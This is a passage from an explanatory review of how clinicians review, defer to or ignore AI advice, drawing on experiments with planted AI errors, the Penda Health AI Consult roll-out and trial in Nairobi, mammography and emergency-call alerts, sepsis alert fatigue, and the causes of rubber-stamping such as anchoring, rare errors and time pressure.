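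Conversational AI can also make clinicians more confident in wrong answers. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians assessed difficult eye cases with and without conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when a correct answer became incorrect. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. This matters for oversight because doubt is what usually prompts a clinician to look again or ask a colleague.

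Much of what LLMs write in clinics is correspondence, so an experiment on patient messages is closer to their daily use than a diagnostic puzzle is. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes how Biro and colleagues (2025) recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with each error adequately.

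Between 65% and 75% of the reviewers therefore failed to correct each error, although correcting the text was their whole task. The figure includes doctors who changed a draft but left the problem in place, so it does not measure how many missed the error completely. It also does not show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made in replies they wrote themselves, which a clinic would also need to know to choose between the two ways of working.

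### Is the machine to blame, or any wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu dispute Qazi and colleagues' conclusion. They argue that wrong information from any source will make diagnoses worse, so doctors' scores may fall after wrong advice for reasons unrelated to its coming from a machine. To show automation bias, a trial has to isolate the machine's own influence.

The objection is a sound criticism of the design. Both groups of doctors used the same chatbot and differed only in whether some of its advice was wrong. To find out whether it matters that the advice comes from an AI, researchers would need another group that received the same wrong text presented as an experienced colleague's opinion. If the doctors who believed an AI wrote it made more mistakes, automation bias would explain the difference. If both groups made equally many, the doctors would be taking advice as people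 usually do. A group given no advice would show how many of these mistakes doctors make without help.

Researchers have already made the comparison between human and machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed to an AI for some and to a human expert for others, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although a label can't reproduce everything that separates a chatbot from a colleague, such as its fluency or constant availability. Experiments can also include a group without advice. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* reports that in 2021 a Japanese hospital department gave 22 physicians 16 cases. Half of the physicians also received an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses for each case, and the lists for eight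 of the cases did not include the right one.

If the objection is correct, doctors are poor at rejecting any plausible wrong advice, and reminding them that a machine produced it is unlikely to improve their oversight much. AI should then be compared with the colleagues and reference works that doctors already consult, which are also sometimes wrong. A tool could lead doctors into errors and still be an improvement on what it replaces. However, hospitals have more control over the tool than over those other sources. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* points out that nobody can regulate the advice physicians give one another, but designers can change how an AI presents its advice.

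### When the patients' recoveries contradict the AI

In all these experiments, clinicians had to spot the error from the case itself. In practice, doctors also see whether their patients get better. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would use this evidence to discover that an AI was wrong.

The researchers recruited doctors through an online survey platform and asked them to imagine treating a rare disease with a drug of unproven effectiveness. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The AI's classification was worthless because both groups responded identically.

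In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, the drug raised every patient's chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. The doctors gave it to 89% of the patients with the "high" label and 56% of those with the "low" label. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51.0 for the second, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 50 was the correct answer. The label therefore led doctors to withhold treatment that would have helped. About 13 of every 30 "low" patients went without the drug, and on the programmed odds, six or seven of them would have recovered with it but did not. Among 30 "high" patients, the corresponding number was one or two.

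In the second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct answer for both was zero.

How the doctors used the drug made the mistake hard to discover. To see that a treatment is useless, a doctor needs to compare treated patients with untreated ones. On average, the doctors in the second experiment left only six or seven of the 30 "high" patients untreated, so they mostly saw people take the drug and recover. Vinas and colleagues think people tend to accept the AI's label, use the drug where they expect it to work, and then credit it with recoveries that would have happened anyway.

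The AI caused only part of this. The doctors thought a useless drug worked even for patients the AI had labelled unresponsive, and earlier research on causal illusions shows that people often make this mistake when most patients recover without treatment. The AI's labels account for the gap of about 20 points between the ratings for the two groups, since the patients did not otherwise differ. An earlier study by the same researchers found the same pattern among members of the public, so medical training did not remove it.

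In the first experiment, neither the doctors' rating of the AI's reliability nor their general attitude to AI predicted how often they gave the treatment. A questionnaire might therefore be of little use to a hospital trying to identify staff who accept AI advice too readily.

The doctors' behaviour was more reasonable than the results suggest, at least at the start. Nobody had told them whether the classification was experimental or well tested, and Vinas and colleagues note that they probably assumed someone had validated it. Most doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The patients also had no history, other illnesses or symptoms that might have made a doctor suspicious, so the doctors had only the label to go on before the first recoveries came in. It is more worrying that 60 outcomes did so little to change their minds.

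### What staged cases leave out

AI advice is wrong far more often in these experiments than it need be in real use. It was wrong in 30% of the mammography test cases and half of the flawed group's cases in the chatbot trial, and 22% of the drafted messages contained an error. The error rate affects how many errors get through even if clinicians always miss the same share. A radiologist who fails to correct 80% of wrong suggestions will leave 24 errors uncorrected in 100 readings if the AI is wrong 30% of the time, but only 4 if it is wrong 5% of the time. Clinicians may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, because they are less alert, but experiments would have to vary the error rate to test this.

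A written case also contains only what its author put there, which removes some chances to catch a mistake. In practice a patient can contradict the AI, as the Londoner with the false diabetes diagnosis did when he met the nurse, and an unsure doctor can order another test or look again the next morning. On the other hand, errors may be harder to catch on a ward, where a doctor has to find the relevant facts that a vignette's author has already selected and written down clearly. An intensive care simulation, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, comes closer to real work. Physicians examined mannequins representing six patients with sepsis, and an experimenter acting as the bedside nurse asked them what fluids and blood pressure drugs to give. Some of the AI's recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

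Most experiments also test one person alone. A hospital prescription may pass a pharmacist and a nurse before it reaches the patient, and in some screening programmes two radiologists read each mammogram. A low catch rate for one reviewer may therefore overstate how many errors reach patients. Later checks may be weaker than they seem, though, because the pharmacist and nurse may see the same AI output or trust that the doctor has checked it. Vignettes are also too short to show how an uncaught error can spread, for example when other staff copy a wrong diagnosis from the record and treat it as established.

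Finally, no patient is harmed if a participant gets the answer wrong. Doctors with a real patient may check more carefully than volunteers in an online study, some of whom take part for a small payment. But fear of legal trouble after overriding the AI can also push those doctors towards following it. Participants also know that researchers are watching, which may make them more careful than usual. These influences work in opposite directions, and their net effect can't be determined from the experiments.

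Most of the experiments also lasted only a single sitting, and even the pathologists used their AI for only 20 images. A clinician who works with the same tool for a year sees thousands of recommendations and may learn which kinds of patient it gets wrong. However, the doctors in the treatment experiments learned little from 60 patients even though the results were immediate and clear, and in practice results come slowly, if at all.

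## What do clinicians do with AI advice when treating real patients?

The fullest evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who are not doctors but have about three years of medical training, and who often have no specialist to ask. In February 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic patient records. The tool ran on GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. Researchers have studied two versions of it in ordinary consultations.

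*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AI tool whose first version gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Use rose from 4% of visits to 47% over eight months. Clinicians tended to skip the tool when a case looked familiar. They rated about a third of its responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up.

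We can learn little from these ratings about what clinicians did with the advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had pressed the button. In 62% of these visits, the clinician made no changes to the record in response to the advice. In 362 visits, the clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient and the tool gave helpful guidance, but the clinician did not act on it.

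In the same records, reviewers judged 115 of the responses potentially harmful, and 67 of these (58%) appeared at least partly in the final record. Clinicians used helpful advice to reduce a risk in 118 visits, which Agweyu and colleagues put at 22% of the opportunities. The two percentages are not a direct comparison of how readily clinicians took bad and good advice, because reducing a risk required the clinician to change something, while harmful advice often did not. In most of the 37 most serious cases, the tool had left something out, for example by endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who never read such a response would have ended up with the same record and still counted as having adopted the advice, so the 58% is better read as an upper limit on deference.

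### Green, yellow and red

The second version, introduced in January 2025, checks the record automatically. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

- **Green** appears as a tick and means the model found no concerns.
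- **Yellow** appears as a ringing bell and means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red** appears as a pop-up and means a safety-critical problem. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can then leave the decision as it was.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. The AI tool showed a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a whoosh through the stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri says she finds the recommendations helpful only about half the time, though they are seldom wrong.

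In early tests, Penda's tool showed a red alert whenever details of the patient's history were missing. This was medically reasonable, but avoiding these alerts would have required much longer notes than Penda's clinicians usually write. Penda raised the threshold for red alerts because clinicians who see too many may begin to ignore them all.

### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without the tool. It ran silently for the clinicians without access, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

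Penda mainly tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response on any part of the consultation was red. If a clinician changes a prescription after a red alert, the tool checks the record again and will probably turn yellow or green. If the clinician acknowledges the alert but changes nothing, the visit stays red.

At the start, the rate was 35–40% in both groups. Clinicians who saw the alerts left almost as many problems uncorrected as those who did not, although Penda's own review found the alerts generally sound. Some of this was because the system was slow when many clinicians used it at once, and red alerts did not always appear in the early weeks. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so the advice came too late.

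Penda sped up the software and asked clinicians to write notes during the visit. In March it also began "active deployment", in which respected colleagues in each clinic coached the others every week, managers praised clinicians who used the tool well, and each clinician was shown their own left-in-red rate and which tenth of their peers they fell in. Many were surprised by how they compared. By the end, the rate had fallen to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Because the technical repairs and the coaching came close together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

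The quality of care also improved, according to independent physicians who rated a random sample of records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March, treatment errors were 12.7% less common with the tool and diagnostic errors were 16.0% less common. In the first month, the reductions were 4.3% and 6.4%, and the data were compatible with no effect.

### Can rewarding adherence teach deference?

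A left-in-red rate counts every unheeded alert as a failure, even when the clinician was right to disregard it. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a high rate could mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or deliberately rejected them. Ranking clinicians on this rate encourages them to read alerts but also discourages them from rejecting any. By the end of the roll-out, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red. They may have corrected every real problem and cleared every false alarm by explaining it, or they may have learned to do whatever made the alerts go away.

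The physicians' ratings help show how good a target the colours were. The table covers both groups of clinicians and gives the share of visits in which the physicians found a meaningful error, broken down by the tool's last response on that part of the visit.

| Part of the visit | Last response red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |
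| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

For diagnosis and treatment, a red alert was associated with a higher risk of error. But the physicians found no meaningful diagnostic error in more than half of the visits whose diagnosis stayed red, so a clinician who cleared every red alert would sometimes have abandoned an acceptable decision. For tests, the colour had no relation to error, so a clinician who changed their orders to clear the alerts would have improved their ranking with no sign of a benefit to patients. The physicians' judgments are an imperfect standard, since two of them rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

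Some clinicians also could not clear alerts they had good reason to reject. One complained that the tool stayed red when they prescribed an injection, even after they recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. In a ranking, this justified override would look the same as neglect.

Clinicians can also get better ratings by writing their notes differently. Notes in the AI group grew to about 600 characters, against 490 in the other group, and the physicians who rated the care saw only the notes. GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, against 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues raise the possibility of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. Clinicians whose notes an LLM checks all day may learn to write notes that LLMs rate highly.

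There is also evidence that clinicians learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45–50% among the others. Clinicians with the tool were avoiding problems before it pointed them out, which deference to alerts cannot explain, although better note-writing might explain part of the drop. The coaching probably did more good than harm here, because the alerts on treatment were usually right and clinicians had been ignoring them. With a less accurate tool, the same incentives would reward clinicians for following its mistakes. A safer ranking would use a sample of alerts that independent reviewers had judged correct.

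### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients did better when clinicians worked with AI Consult. The trial randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51), and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis.

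The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. It happened to 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which was not statistically significant.

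The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer gave an odds ratio below 1, which favours the tool. The groups were unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic, Zimmerman, treating 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other patients. If failures were more common at clinics that treated more of the AI group, the raw rates would make the tool look worse than it was.

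The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Its results make an effect that large unlikely but leave a smaller benefit possible. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that it would take about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. Some clinical officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult during the roll-out, which ended four days before the trial began. Anything they learned from it would have reduced the difference between the groups.

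The expert panel of six Kenyan family physicians did find better records in the AI group. The odds were 1.74 times as high for an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for an appropriate treatment plan. As in the roll-out, these ratings depended on what clinicians wrote down.

### Bad rejections and bad acceptances

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel considered 71.6% of their decisions unjustified. These clinicians could have carelessly followed the advice or carelessly dismissed it. The paper's flow diagram separates the two by tracing each alert from the quality of the advice to the clinician's response.

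| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All advice | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Decisions the panel judged unjustified | 15 | 487 | 214 | 716 |

Of the 716 unjustified decisions, 15 were full acceptances of the advice, 214 were rejections, and 487 were cases in which the clinician followed only part of it. At most 41 of those 487 could have involved neutral or unsafe advice, so in at least 446 the clinician followed only part of advice that the panel considered good. In these consultations, under-reliance was a far more common failure than deference.

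Clinicians had only a modest ability to tell good advice from bad. They rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the good advice. They fully followed the two kinds about equally often (21% and 20%), although 42 unsafe alerts are too few for a precise estimate. Because good advice was 22 times as common as unsafe advice, clinicians rejected 206 good recommendations and only 17 unsafe ones. Rejecting advice was therefore not worthwhile overall.

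However, the 71.6% figure makes clinicians' performance look worse than it was. The panel appears to have expected them to follow good advice fully, since it judged 180 full acceptances justified, exactly the number of good recommendations that clinicians followed fully. Yet 424 of the 918 good recommendations were only "mostly" safe and appropriate, and a clinician who left out part of one may have left out the part that was unsafe or inappropriate. The panel also judged from written notes, whereas the clinician could see and question the patient. The low rate of treatment failure suggests that many of these decisions did little harm, at least within two weeks.

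The sample also contained only red alerts, where the model had flagged a problem with the clinician's work, so it cannot show how clinicians respond when the AI's assessment matches theirs. The trial gave clinicians no extra encouragement to follow the advice, so its results describe what they do without it.

### A warning after the radiologist's own reading

German radiologists accepted about half of the AI's warnings in PRAIM, a study of breast cancer screening that ran from July 2021 to February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. At least one radiologist used AI for 260,739 of them. The authors' affiliations include Vara, which makes the software.

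The radiologist first read the mammogram without the AI's warning. If they judged it normal but the software considered it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times (48%). A group of radiologists then discussed the accepted cases before any further tests. They recalled 541 of the women, and 204 of these had breast cancer.

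Acting on the alerts helped those 204 women, whose cancers the screening would otherwise have missed at that visit, although some of the cancers might never have caused harm. Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. If cancer was a quarter as common among the rejected cases as among the accepted ones, the radiologists would have missed about 55 cancers. The researchers plan to look for missed cancers in two to three years of follow-up data.

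The same software also labelled the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's list before anyone had read them. This is a better test of deference, because a radiologist who trusts the label has less reason to search. Radiologists in the AI group clearly did not accept every label unread, since they sent 8,032 of the 154,891 "normal" cases to the group discussion, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses. They spent less time on "normal" cases, a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for cases with no label, but easy images should take less time. These figures would not include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

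Radiologists detected cancer in 6.7 of every 1,000 women in the AI group, against 5.7 in the comparison group. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, and some used it mainly for images it had already labelled normal, so the researchers had to correct statistically for that choice.

### Cardiac arrests on emergency calls

An older Danish trial is a starker example of advice that changed almost nothing. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of software that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019 and warned the dispatcher when it suspected that someone's heart had stopped. Early recognition matters because the dispatcher can tell the caller how to give chest compressions. The researchers showed the warning on a random half of the calls and suppressed it on the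 others.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they saw the software's warning and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the warnings did not make recognition faster. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests that the software had flagged on their screens.

The dispatchers' reluctance was understandable, since only 17.8% of the warnings concerned a real cardiac arrest. Following every warning in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances, about 28 for each additional arrest, raising total dispatches by 2.7%. The ambulance service is better placed to decide whether the extra journeys are worth making, because a dispatcher on a call sees only one doubtful warning and cannot weigh these totals. Because each dispatcher decided alone, patients hardly benefited from the software's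 greater sensitivity.

### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who receive many alerts, especially irrelevant ones, tend to stop responding to them, which researchers call alert fatigue. It was common long before LLMs, in the simple rule-based systems that warn prescribers about harmful drug interactions. In published studies, prescribers overrode between 55% and 98% of these warnings. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed reviewed 44 studies of the warnings and think poor acceptance limits how much the systems can protect patients.

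An override rate alone does not measure alert fatigue, just as an acceptance rate alone does not measure rubber-stamping. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined an alert about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it in 742 of 1,243 cases. In 650 of those, the reason they chose was that they would measure the pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are often sensible next steps, but clinicians could also choose them just to dismiss the alert.

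How an alert interrupts the work makes a large difference to its effect. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital that sorted its drug alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts led to the interception of 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2%, and reminders just 1% (517 of 52,146). The levels also differed in how serious the problems were, so the format doesn't fully explain the gap. The other reminders still added to the noise around the alerts that mattered.

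Whether clinicians accept advice also depends on how relevant it is. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers an alert that appears only when a patient's genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted it in 1,479 of 2,361 cases (63%), but in only 40% of cases where the patient had taken this kind of drug before. The earlier use may have reassured clinicians that the patient tolerated the drug, or made prescribing it a habit.

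Sepsis alerts show how clinicians can learn to ignore an inaccurate tool. The first version of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025). At one large health system in 2023, staff acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts (*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, 2026). A nurse who ignored every alert would have been right about seven times in eight, but would also have ignored the alerts that were correct. The second version still produced many false alarms when *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays.

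Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for a while. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off early alerts that look false, and muting those also silences the later alerts, which come when treatment is most urgent. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) modelled the effect of muting on the second version of the sepsis model and found that its predictions became hardly better than chance.

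Patients seem to benefit when staff respond to sepsis alerts. In an older study of TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins, hospital deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. This does not prove that the quick response saved lives, because clinicians may respond fastest to the patients whose sepsis is easiest to recognise and treat. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) describes another hospital, which sent its alerts to nurses, who passed about 55% of them on to physicians. Patients whose alerts reached a physician were more likely to receive antibiotics in time. The nurses filtered out some false alarms before they could tire the physicians.

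### When neglect is the main failure, and when deference is

In most of these settings, clinicians ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, though the experiments with planted errors might suggest the opposite. In Kenya, this was partly because bad advice was much rarer than in those experiments, at 4.2% of red alerts. Clinicians there followed 60% of the unsafe advice at least partly and rejected 22% of the good advice outright. At these rates, following unsafe advice would have become the more common failure only if more than about 27% of the alerts had been unsafe. Clinicians can therefore be quite susceptible to bad advice, as the experiments found, and still make most of their mistakes by ignoring good advice.

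What happens when the clinician does nothing matters just as much. AI Consult's red alerts, the Danish warnings and the sepsis alerts were all added to work that a person was already doing. If the person ignored them, their own decision stood, and acting on them took effort. In the Kenyan roll-out, a typical visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. A tired or hurried clinician will tend to neglect such advice.

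Draft notes, letters and suggested diagnostic codes enter the record as the AI wrote them if the clinician only signs, so tired or hurried clinicians tend to defer to the AI. This is why the primary care physicians who edited AI-drafted messages left most of the planted errors uncorrected, while clinical officers in Nairobi could dismiss a pop-up that was probably right. A green tick or a "normal" label carries the same risk as a draft, because a clinician who accepts it has nothing further to do. In the Kenyan roll-out, physicians found treatment errors in a third of the visits where the treatment plan's final rating was green.

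The severity of errors matters as well as their number, since accepting one dangerous recommendation can do more harm than many rejections with trivial consequences. Penda's safety reports from the roll-out give a rough idea of severity. Of seven reports about patients whose clinicians had the tool, three involved alerts that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. One of the three concerned an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen who died. The tool had recommended oxygen in several red alerts, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The tool's advice did not create a new danger in any of the seven cases. However, seven reports are too few to rule out rare harm from following the advice, and Penda's own staff reviewed them.

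Most of the evidence from real patient care concerns alerts and warnings, so the findings that clinicians neglect AI advice offer little reassurance about tools that produce drafts, such as AI scribes.

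## Why does review turn into rubber-stamping?

Some clinicians sign AI output unread because they are careless, but several features of the work also push conscientious clinicians to do so. These causes can overlap, and researchers have tested some much better than others.

### The cost of checking

When checking a draft takes as long as writing it, only a shallow review saves any time. Even when a full check is faster than writing, a shallow review can save much more. Suppose a GP takes eight minutes to write a referral letter, and software drafts one from the patient's record in a few seconds. Reading the draft for sense takes one minute, while a full check of each drug, date and test result against the record takes six. Over 15 letters a day, the quick read saves an hour and a quarter more than the full check. If the practice has already filled that time with appointments, the GP no longer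 has time for the full check.

The effort of checking varies with the kind of output. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can look at it. A written diagnosis is harder to check, because weighing the symptoms and the alternatives takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests this may be why AI raised detection rates in randomised trials of mammography and colonoscopy, while doctors who could consult GPT-4 on written cases scored about the same as doctors who could not. This is only a hypothesis. The GPT-4 trial did not measure how the doctors checked GPT-4's answers, and its researchers suggested other explanations, such as poor prompting and doctors' attachment to their first impressions.

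To check a "normal" label on an image, the radiologist would have to search the whole image, which is the work the label is meant to save.

The best test of whether difficulty in checking AI output contributes to over-reliance comes from outside medicine. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had online participants solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and checking the AI's route was much quicker than finding one, but not when the maze was easy. Clinical evidence is less direct. Rosbach and colleagues point out that automation bias also appears when people have only one task to do, so competing demands can't be the whole explanation. The difficulty of checking the output may be part of it.

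### Rare errors

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes a paradox in how people supervise automated industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a process because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, then ask a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated observers cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display that barely changes. Operators also lose the skills they need to recognise a fault and take over, because the machine now does the work that kept those skills in practice. Supervisors get less practice as machines improve, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

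Reviewers' expectation that the AI is right adds to the problem. Suppose an AI's summaries are wrong one time in 100, and a reviewer notices an oddity that occurs ten times as often in wrong summaries as in right ones. The summary is still about 91% likely to be right. A reviewer who ignores such oddities will usually be right, and each uneventful approval makes ignoring the next one seem more reasonable. That may be sensible for a trivial detail, but a 9% chance of a false diabetes diagnosis justifies a phone call to check.

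In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe measured how the rarity of cancer affects breast screening. They added 50 mammograms showing cancer to a hospital's ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%. Someone checking an accurate AI tool is also looking for something rare, though the study tested the search for cancers rather than for an AI's mistakes.

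The rarity of errors probably makes review worse, but reviewers also miss common errors, as the radiologists did in the mammography experiment with a simulated AI.

### Seeing an answer first

Anchoring is the tendency of a first piece of information to pull later judgments towards it, even when that information is irrelevant. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. A doctor who reads "likely angina" in a record may ask first about chest pain on exertion, and will then have more facts that fit angina than fit other diagnoses.

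Some evidence suggests that AI output changes how people examine images as well as what they conclude. In the eye-tracking study of NHS breast-screening readers, gaze patterns changed only when the prompts were incorrect, but the study was small, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

Rosbach and colleagues modelled each pathologist's final estimate of the share of tumour cells as a mixture of the pathologist's own first estimate and the AI's figure. The AI's figure counted for nearly as much as the pathologist's first estimate. Pathologists with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the AI less.

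When an adviser is well-intentioned and has reached a view independently, moving about halfway towards the advice is generally rational. People usually move less. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way on average, and a study in which GPs judging cancer risk with an AI moved 54%. By that standard the pathologists used advice rather well. They still went wrong because they only partly discounted the AI's bad estimates.

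The participants in this experiment made their own estimates before they saw the AI's. A clinician who opens a file that already contains the AI's answer has no estimate of their own to compare it with, so anchoring may be stronger in ordinary work than it was here.

### Fluent text

LLMs write confident, well-formed sentences whether or not the content is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study in which clinical experts rated GPT-4's descriptions of the typical features of 184 diseases. They found 56% good enough for teaching, 28% partly deficient and 16% inadequate. Anyone who judged the descriptions by their prose would often have been misled.

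The same review found no study that directly tested the common assumption that fluency makes readers trust such text more. Its search was narrow, with a single author choosing sources from four databases. Trials of chatbot advice in medicine have mostly varied whether the advice was right, not how well it read. The closest evidence is that clinicians grew more confident when they used conversational AI on eye cases, but they received extra information along with the polished prose.

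A proper test of whether fluent writing makes errors harder to notice would give clinicians the same wrong advice as flowing text and as a bare list, then count how many catch the error in each. The result is hard to predict because a written argument may make readers less alert, but it can also reveal a false premise that a score alone would hide, such as a symptom the patient never had.

### Time pressure

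Time pressure seems the most obvious cause. In theory, it uses up the attention a person needs to question advice, but experiments have had mixed results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. Time limits strengthened anchoring when people predicted students' performance with an AI's help, but had no significant effect on it in a study of how consumers judge prices. Among the pathologists, the ten-second countdown did not make harmful switches more common, but it did increase the weight they gave to the AI's figure.

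Researchers may disagree partly because they treat more reliance on AI as a worse outcome. The countdown also made the pathologists' unaided estimates less accurate, and having the AI made up for some of that loss. A reviewer whose judgment has suffered from haste has good reason to rely on a tool, and will do better on average if the tool is accurate. But when the tool is wrong, the hurried reviewer's own estimate does less to correct it.

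Experiments that set a separate time limit for each case also cannot measure how doctors divide their time between cases. A doctor with 60 results to sign before going home will probably spend less time on the outputs that look routine, and a convincing error is likely to be among them.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who has lost the relevant skill can study an output carefully and approve it because nothing looks wrong. The best-known evidence that AI might cause such a loss comes from colonoscopy. The doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspected ones on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

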